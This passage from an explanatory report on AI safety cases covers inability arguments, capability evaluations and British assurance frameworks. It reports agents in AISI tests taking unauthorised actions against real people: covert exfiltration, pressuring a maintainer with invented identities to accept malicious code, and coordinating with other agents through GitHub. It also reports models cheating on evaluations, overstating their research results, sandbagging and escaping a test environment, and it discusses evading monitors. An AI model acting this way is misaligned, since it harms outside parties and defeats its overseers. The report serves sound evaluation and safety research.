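Expert judgement can cover things that no test does, such as whether criminals would bother with a particular route. But it reflects what informed people believe, so their agreement that a model is far too weak for an attack supports an inability argument only as far as experts are good at this kind of prediction.

The laboratory trial offers a rare check on expert predictions. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were roughly half the first figure and a fifth of the second. But more than half of the group without AI succeeded at cell culture, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anyone who cites expert opinion in an inability argument should report how well those experts have predicted earlier results.

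Experts also mark work that a computer can't mark, but some models may now be too good for them to judge. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions tests on which models have already overtaken the expert graders. A grader who doesn't understand a correct answer may mark it wrong, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

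Trends across successive models also provide evidence, because they measure the pace of progress and give a rough idea of what to expect from the next model. If a new model scores well below the trend, evaluators should suspect a fault in the test. If it scores on the trend and the danger threshold is far away, the developer has some reason to believe the low score. A trend cannot rule out an unusual strength in a particular model, because it averages over many tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so progress on single tasks is uneven.

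Measured trends also depend on how many tokens a test allows. AISI had estimated, from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task, that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year to mid-2026, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

The difference matters when a developer decides how long a safety case should last. If the danger threshold were a time horizon of 16 hours, a model with a 2-hour horizon would be three doublings away, or 14 months at the slower pace. A model with a 14-hour horizon would be less than one month away. AISI measured these two horizons at the frontier with small and large budgets, so the developer could have a year or a few weeks depending on the budget used.

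### Models that hold back or recognise a test

All this evidence depends on the model doing its best. A sandbagging model fails on purpose, so its failures do not show that it lacks the capability. In December 2025 AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such games, one team prepares models that may hide something, and another team tries to find out which ones do.

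A developer who relies on a method for detecting sandbagging needs to know how often it misses a model that is holding back, and how often it wrongly flags one that is weak. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. A method that caught all ten sandbagging models in a test could still miss up to 26% of such models. Researchers also have to create the sandbagging models for these tests, and a model that learned to hold back during ordinary training might do it differently.

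A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, only during tests has to recognise them. In April 2026, AISI announced that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and taken steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is ignorant of its situation, and an argument that rules out sandbagging on that ground needs evidence that the model is ignorant. The result doesn't show that the agent performed differently because of what it had learned.

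In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating usually inflates a model's score, which makes an inability argument harder to sustain. But if evaluators discard the runs in which the model cheated, they don't learn whether it could have solved those tasks honestly. To find out, they have to repair the tasks and run them again.

### What happened when AISI removed the safeguards

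An inability claim covers the model without safeguards, so evaluators have to switch the safeguards off. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. The models had access to the open internet, as a human attacker would, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. Both were common practice in such tests.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

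In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI gives several causes for the agents' misbehaviour. The task was hard, and faulty instructions made it harder in some runs, though agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough. AISI could not say for certain whether the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

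The runs were also not independent, which undermines the statistics. An agent left public messages on the software site GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Applying the formula for repeated failures to such a test would give a misleading answer, so evaluators need to keep runs apart for sound evidence as well as for security.

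AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and made three changes before resuming them. It tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It also began designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, with extra checks that the intended solution works. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that several teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that the institute could now resume most of its evaluations. This announcement came about two months after the incident, a long delay for anyone waiting to decide whether to release a model.

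OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes offline environments for training and testing its frontier models, and an exercise in which its strongest models tried to break out of them. Testing offline is a sensible precaution, but it changes what the test measures. An agent without the internet can't look up a known flaw or download a program it needs. If it fails, the developer has to show that it would also have failed with a connection, for example by copying the relevant tools and documents into the sealed environment before the test.

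## Whether inability arguments still hold for current models

As of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can truthfully claim that its strongest model, without safeguards, is too weak to help with cyber attacks. In biology, Anthropic still makes an inability claim, but only about new kinds of weapon. For automated AI research, one test gives some support for a narrow inability claim.

### Cyber attacks, 2023 to 2026

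Early results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) suited an inability argument well. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of early 2023 could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert just under ten minutes, but not much longer ones. By mid-2025 the best models could complete half of the tasks that take an expert over an hour, and that task length was doubling about every eight months.

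| When | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks | Models solved just over 10% |
| 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | Models solved about 50% |
| April 2026 | Expert-level tasks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack |
| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | A newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
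| November 2026 | Zero Energy, a better defended company network | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts |

The last three tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Mythos Preview finished the attack two months later.

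OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program worked, which might take an expert 12 hours. Cooling Tower matters because it resembles the infrastructure in the template's example. The Decoder notes that no model had passed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

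### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger defences than the institute's (AISI's) earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no planted route for the model to find. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

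| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78%, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after repeated failures. The British template allows an amateur attacker $1,000, which would pay for five runs at the median cost. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

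Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen models work this way in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. On the other hand, the models had no internet connection.

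These limits weaken the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a real company, but they do little to help a developer show that it can't. A test without defenders leaves open whether the model could evade them, and in a safety case the developer has to resolve such questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would not make a strong inability argument either. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Leaving out the planted route also makes failure harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the network can be broken into until somebody does it. Here, only the Astra models' success showed that Sol had missed something.

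### The premise that fails

The inability argument is still logically valid, but for the strongest models, the premise that the model scored below the danger threshold is now false. This premise is claim C7.1 in the template, and in the worked example the threshold was the average score of cybersecurity apprentices. Models that solve most expert-level tasks score far above that threshold. Without C7.1, the template has no support for its claim that the system gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks (C2.1).

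C2.1 is probably false as well as unsupported. Losing its support does not prove it false, since a model could be good at hacking puzzles without being useful to a criminal. But on Zero Energy the models carried out the whole attack with no human help, so an amateur with the same model and no safeguards would have to contribute very little.

The claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks (C2.2) is also in doubt. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could call such attacks speculative. OpenAI now has a "Critical" threshold for cyber security, which a model reaches if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

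In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI said the Zero Energy results supported that judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used programs and mobile systems, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified.

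An inability argument might still work for a much weaker model. The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton scored 18 models on attacks against a network. Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 4. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking no longer held when Booz Allen gave additional attack software to Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th with a score of 13. A developer whose model scores low therefore has to repeat the test with the best tools attackers can get.

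### Biological weapons

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped ruling out that their models could provide uplift in biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, explains that the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies applied the burden of proof properly when they stopped relying on an inability claim they could no longer defend.

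AISI's results support their caution. In one study, people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The best models were also up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

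The evidence on practical work is less clear. The models in AISI's 2025 report still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, and Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant benefit to novices in a real laboratory. So a developer might still have argued in 2025 that the model could write a protocol but could not get a novice through it. This is much weaker than arguing that the model lacks the knowledge, because it depends on the user's lack of practical skill.

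Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic's remaining inability claim is therefore about novel weapons.

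The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Results on the Zero Energy range give some support to that doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, so the success rate alone would have given no warning. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

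More detailed measurements can show progress before a model completes a whole task. On The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose for a year and a half before any model finished the attack. Evaluators could count those steps because they had designed the attack themselves. Listing the steps towards a weapon that nobody has invented is much harder, so Anthropic's remaining claim is also the hardest to build good tests for.

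### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is a worry because a model able to improve AI by itself could speed up progress until people can no longer check the results. The research group Epoch AI tested part of this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

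A developer could use this to support a limited inability claim that the model, working alone with a budget of that size, cannot match a recent human advance in training methods. The claim is specific enough to check and the gap is wide, but it covers only one method and a small budget. A large AI company could run vastly more experiments, and 15% of a gain is worth having if the model can produce it repeatedly.

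It is also doubtful that dangerous acceleration requires this capability. A company might move much faster if its researchers supplied the ideas and its models did the engineering. Models have improved quickly at engineering. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, their success rate on AISI's hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to above 40%. To rule out acceleration, a developer would need to measure how much faster its researchers work with the model.

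Epoch AI's test also becomes less informative over time. Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their results couldn't show whether they would have invented it. They did better than the older pair but did not fully solve the task, which suggests they remain somewhat weak at carrying out research. For each new model, evaluators will need a recent discovery that is missing from its training data. They also have to measure the gain themselves, because the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results.

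Models have also improved on AISI's simplified tests of self-replication, a capability relevant to loss of human control. In these tests a model tries to copy itself to other computers, and success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model attempt this spontaneously. That is reassuring, but it doesn't support an inability argument, because it concerns how models behave rather than what they are able to do.

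### How released weights shorten the life of a claim

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

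If that lag applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it between about March and June 2027, counting from AISI's November tests. AISI warns against such predictions because its comparison does not show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, anyone who relies on an inability argument to publish weights should expect the next generation of open models to need a different argument within months. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so the inability argument for it has to stay true as people find better tools and training for it.

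Open models also change the baseline for measuring uplift. In the template's worked example, people without the AI system had only internet search. Criminals can now download a capable model, so a company could truthfully say that its own product gives them nothing new. That might be a fair argument for releasing a mediocre model, but it isn't evidence that the total risk is acceptable. If every company used this argument, each could justify its release by citing the others' models.

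In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyber attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers were running hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no capability beyond a typical attacker's. But the models made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the template's definition leaves out this throughput uplift.

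### Arguing from safeguards instead

The AI Security Institute anticipated this problem when it published the template. It expected developers of systems with "medium" capability to combine safeguards against misuse with some remaining inability claims. It said a safety case for more capable systems would also have to deal with models that might hide their abilities or themselves try to get round the safeguards.

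A simple formula shows how the argument changes. Let N be the number of people who try to misuse a model each year, b the share who get past its safeguards, p₀ the chance that an attacker succeeds without the model, and p₁ the chance with it. The number of extra successful attacks per year is then

N × b × (p₁ − p₀)

In an inability argument, the developer claims that p₁ − p₀ is close to zero, so b hardly matters. Once that claim fails, the developer has to show that b is small. Suppose 2,000 people attempt an attack, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 11%. Without safeguards, there would be 200 extra successful attacks. If only 5% of attackers got past the safeguards, there would be 10 extra.

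The developer then has to defend these premises:

1. Attackers can reach the model only through the safeguards. Stolen weights or resold access would make this false.
2. Getting past the safeguards takes more skill, time or money than most attackers will spend.
3. The people who tested the safeguards were at least as good at this as the attackers.
4. The company will notice when somebody gets through, and will respond before much harm follows.
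5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such a case for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Testers first measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The company enters that estimate into an uplift model to calculate how far the extra effort would discourage misuse. It keeps updating the result while the system is in use, so it can react if the risk rises. This approach handles change over time better than the inability template does, but the accuracy of the result depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and how easily they give up.

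OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra shows the kind of evidence a company can offer, although it is not a formal safety case. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives accounts that seem risky a model that refuses more. It also had people inside and outside the company look for ways round the safeguards, and it retests the model against the tricks they found. Only approved security specialists can use a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less, and OpenAI continues to monitor their use.

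The refusal rate is evidence for the second premise, but it isn't enough on its own. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore has to catch people after their first few attempts. It also has to worry about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on almost any request. If one person finds such a trick and shares it, b rises for everyone at once.

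AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but its experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. A developer can use results like these to argue that misuse takes a lot of effort. This argument may be enough if the attackers are amateurs, but it is much less convincing if they work for a foreign intelligence service.

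Deciding what is acceptable is also harder than in the inability template, which leaves out a system's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies should weigh how much their models help defenders, because the same skills serve both attackers and defenders. A developer of open-weight models can point to the benefits, but it can't control access, and users can easily bypass the safeguards. Once its model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer therefore loses the inability argument and, largely, the argument from safeguards.

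## How safety cases for AI are used in Britain

Two groups in Britain work on safety cases for AI, mostly separately. Safety engineers, many of them at the University of York, work on products that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars and hospital software, and usually draw their arguments in GSN. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on frontier models. Buyers and regulators often demand a safety case for products like these engineers work on, but nobody in Britain has the power to demand one for a frontier model.

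### AMLAS: six stages for a machine-learned component

Richard Hawkins and five colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. The method covers one machine-learned component at a time, such as the part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians, and starts from the safety requirements of the larger system. At each of the six stages, the team using the method gathers evidence and fills in a GSN pattern. The completed patterns link together to form a safety case for the component.

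For the fictional hospital tool that sorts head scans, the stages would go roughly like this:

1. Scoping. The team describes the tool, the hospital and what the hospital's own safety work requires of the model, which is to put urgent scans near the front of the queue. The first pattern supplies the top goal, that the model meets this requirement in this hospital.
2. Safety requirements. Nobody can test a model against a phrase like "near the front", so the team replaces it with requirements that a data scientist can measure. Some concern performance, for instance that at least 95% of urgent scans go in the top band. Others concern robustness, for instance that the figure holds when a patient has moved during the scan. With the second pattern, the team argues that a model meeting the measurable requirements would also meet the original one.
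3. Data. The team specifies what the scans must be like under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Scans from another make of machine might not be relevant, and a collection with no rare kinds of bleeding is incomplete. The team assembles separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification, and argues that each is good enough for its purpose.
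4. Learning. The developers train the model, keep a log of their choices and test the result on the second set of scans. They argue that the choices were sound and that the model meets the requirements on those scans.
5. Verification. People with some independence from the developers test the model on scans that the developers have never seen, and argue from the results that it meets each requirement. For some kinds of model they can add mathematical proofs.
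6. Deployment. The team connects the model to the hospital's systems, tests everything together and decides how staff will notice and handle the model's mistakes. The last argument is that the original requirement still holds in use.

The team returns to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem in it. For example, if the model fails verification on scans from an older machine, the team may need more data from that machine, and would then have to redo the arguments about data, learning and verification.

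The main difference between AMLAS and the British cyber inability template is that the template begins with a finished model. A developer with only a finished model and its test scores could fill in most of the verification pattern in AMLAS, but very little of the rest.

AMLAS would be hard to apply to a frontier model because it assumes the component has a definite job. At the second stage, the developer of a general-purpose model could not list everything the model should do well, but could list a few things it must never do, which is how an inability argument starts. The data stage is harder still, because it is not clear what "balanced" would mean for text gathered from much of the internet, as opposed to a set of head scans.

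### The BIG argument for whole systems

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, extends the approach to complete AI systems, including those built on frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, integrated because it joins the social and technical parts of the case, and grounded because it keeps to established safety engineering.

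It has three layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether people keep proper control over their own lives. The middle layer concerns the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, including what happens when it meets conditions its designers did not plan for. The lowest layer concerns the AI model. The team can use AMLAS for a model with a narrow job, but for a general-purpose model it needs an argument about hazardous behaviour arising from abilities that nobody deliberately designed.

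An inability argument could fit into that lowest layer, as one branch of a much larger case. The top layer would then cover whether the system's benefits justify its risks, which the cyber template leaves to others. In the hospital example, the tool helps patients with bleeding on the brain by making everyone else wait slightly longer. A case about risk alone might include the longer wait only as a hazard to keep small, but the ethical argument would need a reason why it is fair to the patients who wait.

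The drawback is that the safety case becomes very large. Reviewers who can judge a test of hacking ability may have no particular expertise in fairness, and will often disagree about fairness however good the evidence is.

### Templates in the other notation

Some British safety engineers use CAE instead of GSN. In 2021, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues published CAE templates for autonomous systems. The templates cover hazard analysis, safety requirements, a component that uses machine learning and changes to the system over time. They also include general-purpose defeaters, which an author can use to look for weak points.

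One of the templates is for a system with a safety monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that watches the machine-learned component and can override it. A car might have a learned system that plans a route through traffic and a conventional program that brakes if anything is too close. The author of the safety case can then claim less about the learned component, which nobody fully understands, and more about the monitor, which engineers can analyse by ordinary methods. This resembles a control argument for a frontier model, but the comparison fails if the model is capable enough to find a way around its monitor, a problem that does not arise with cars.

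### What the rules require in defence, health and transport

None of the main British rules for these fields requires GSN.

| Field | Rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Defence Standard 00-56, where a contract applies it | A safety case for the system, including any AI in it |
| Health software, for makers | DCB0129 | A hazard log and a clinical safety case report |
| Health software, for hospitals and other users | DCB0160 | The user's own hazard log and clinical safety case report |
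| Trials of self-driving vehicles | Government code of practice, which is not law | A safety case, with a shortened version for the public |
| Self-driving vehicles in general use | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorisation, with the details left to regulations |

Safety cases are most established in defence, where most military aircraft have one written in GSN. The Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It applies alongside the ministry's existing safety rules, so a team that puts a machine-learning component in a weapon or a ship must still cover it in the ordinary safety case.

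The two health standards apply in England, under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who takes responsibility for the safety case. The standards cover health software in general, with or without AI, and NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations relies on both. The division between maker and user is sensible because, in the scan example, the maker can show that the tool puts 95% of urgent scans in the top band, but only the hospital can show that a radiologist reads every scan within two hours.

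This arrangement has a gap when the maker builds its tool on another company's frontier model. The maker owes a safety case for the tool, but the standards do not oblige the supplier of a general-purpose model to provide the evidence that the case needs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complains more broadly that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. It also finds the law patchy, with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

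The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves open how to achieve this and does not mention safety cases by name. The Law Commissions, whose recommendations led to the Act, had proposed in 2022 that manufacturers submit a safety case.

### AISI's programme of August 2024

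When AISI announced its research on safety cases, it quoted the same defence standard that the engineers use. But while York could assume that a hospital tool was feasible and ask how to argue that it was safe, AISI wanted arguments for models that did not exist yet, whose safety might depend on methods nobody had invented.

AISI planned to write sketches of safety cases, advise companies and other researchers on theirs, and look for faults in the results. It began working with two unnamed frontier AI companies and several research groups. Apollo Research was to work on tests that look inside a model, Redwood Research on AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence.

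AISI acknowledged in the announcement that researchers agreed on little. They disagreed about whether capable models would try to get round safety measures, whether people could use other AI to supervise systems cleverer than themselves, and whether mathematical proofs of safety could become practical. AISI gave these disagreements as a reason to start early, since critics can examine a written argument in public and use it to plan experiments.

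AISI also pointed out that a safety case for AI would depend heavily on failed attempts to prove the system unsafe. For example, a developer might report that a red team, a group hired to attack the system, could not break its defences. This is weak evidence unless the developer also argues that the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard. A developer making an inability argument needs to argue the same about its evaluators.

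AISI thought the notations GSN and CAE were useful for incomplete arguments, but was unsure how much structure suited AI. It expected the most important details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation. This is a fair point about inability arguments, since their worst problems are in the tests rather than the diagram.

### The papers of 2025

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, 2025) sets out AISI's general argument for safety cases. It argues that writing and reviewing them would help companies keep many of their promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. For instance, a company that had promised to limit its models' risk would have to state the limit and defend it. The paper also lists open questions, such as which notation to use and what the top claim of a frontier safety case should be.

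Two other papers that AISI staff helped to write went into the details of particular arguments. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) deals with an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company, which must not smuggle out sensitive data. In the test, a red team builds models that try to do exactly that in a copy of the agent's working environment. The developer then has to defend three claims:

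1. The red team brought out the full ability of the models to steal data.
2. The company's defences work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The developer made cautious assumptions when it estimated the probability of a theft from the results.

The first claim is about elicitation, just as in an inability argument.

The second paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), is about an agent that does AI research and could sabotage it, perhaps by inventing results. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers. The paper's argument has four claims: the agent has become good at debating; an agent that debates well is mostly honest; the agent will not become much less honest in use; and the developer can tolerate a few errors. Nobody yet knows whether the second claim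 is true, so the sketch cannot be used to approve an agent today, though it is quite useful for deciding what to research.

### Are safety cases still part of AISI's work?

Indirect evidence suggests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer treats safety cases as a separate line of work. In 2025 its website listed three posts under the heading "Safety Cases", the last from February of that year. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2024 announcement, has since left. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), which lists witnesses for an October 2026 hearing, describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

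On 12 October 2026, the day before that hearing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out what it wanted from developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The document announces work with companies on practices and controls for developing models securely and with suitable transparency, which could later become formal standards. It describes this as a shared effort to which AISI contributes expertise, and says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Its introduction discusses best practice, controls and technical standards rather than safety cases.

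The change of vocabulary may matter less than it seems, because a company that follows a good testing standard would produce much of the evidence that a safety case needs. But a company that only has to show compliance may never explain why the recommended steps make its model safe.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at York, who compare AI unfavourably with aerospace, think that work on frontier safety cases has adopted the term from safety engineering but omitted much of its substance. They looked at 13 papers and company policies, including several from AISI. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this works only if the researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use. Otherwise, they argue, the researchers should drop the term and describe their work as presenting evidence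 at deployment.

This is slightly overstated. British industries adopted safety cases mainly to make their reasoning explicit, and that reason applies to AI even if none of their other techniques do.

Their main complaint, that these cases neglect most of a system's life, is stronger. They cite the influential framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, which deliberately concentrates on deployment decisions, although it says developers could adapt it to training decisions. They say Hilton and colleagues mention earlier steps but leave them largely unexplored, and they object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because dividing the argument could hide how one stage affects another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. In their view, the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety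 depends on the organisation that runs it.

Events in the summer of 2026 made the complaint more pressing. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how agents from an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. A safety case completed just before release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

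### Their case study in GSN

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their preferred alternative with an argument in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by considering two of the many events that could cause such an impact. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding different aims. The second is a model having capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

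The argument for each event divides into controls during development, controls at deployment and controls afterwards, with evidence for each. Feakins and colleagues also work through how a developer might reduce the weapons risk:

1. The capability comes partly from dangerous material in the training data. The developer cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect.
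3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. Somebody with authority, the "risk owner", decides whether to accept what remains. This includes side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because of the training in step 2.

An inability template covers whether the finished model can help to make a weapon, but not whether the developer could reasonably have filtered the training data better. Under the British principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, the second question matters even when the model passes its tests.

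The case study's evidence consists of published research on methods such as data filtering and attack-resistant prompts. This shows that the methods exist, but not that anyone has applied them successfully to a particular model. In GSN terms, the case study is closer to a pattern than to a safety case. A company using it would have to replace each citation with results from its own system.

Feakins and colleagues also note that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the end of humanity counts as infinitely severe, then even a tiny probability produces an infinite risk. They suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so a developer following the principle could never stop adding precautions. The developer would need some other rule, such as a maximum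 acceptable probability.

### A reply from the AISI side

AISI's own work supports a good reply to this criticism. Its 2024 definition covers safety in a "training or deployment context", so the institute never limited the idea to finished models. The debate sketch is mostly about training. It is an attempt to explain why a particular training method would make an agent honest, and it requires the developer to keep training the agent while it is in use. Feakins and colleagues list this sketch among the works they criticise, but also cite it as a source for their own case study.

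AISI could also defend using separate arguments for separate decisions, because a company has different evidence when it decides whether to train a model, whether to let its staff use it and whether to release it. Naval safety cases change similarly from stage to stage. York's objection would still apply if nobody connected the separate arguments.

The deeper reply is that AI developers lack the kind of predictive theory that aerospace engineers have. An engineer who thickens a part can calculate how much stronger it will be before anyone flies the aircraft. AI developers who change a model's training have to test the model to find out how its abilities changed. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Deliberative alignment is part of development, but researchers had to test the trained model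 to measure its effect.

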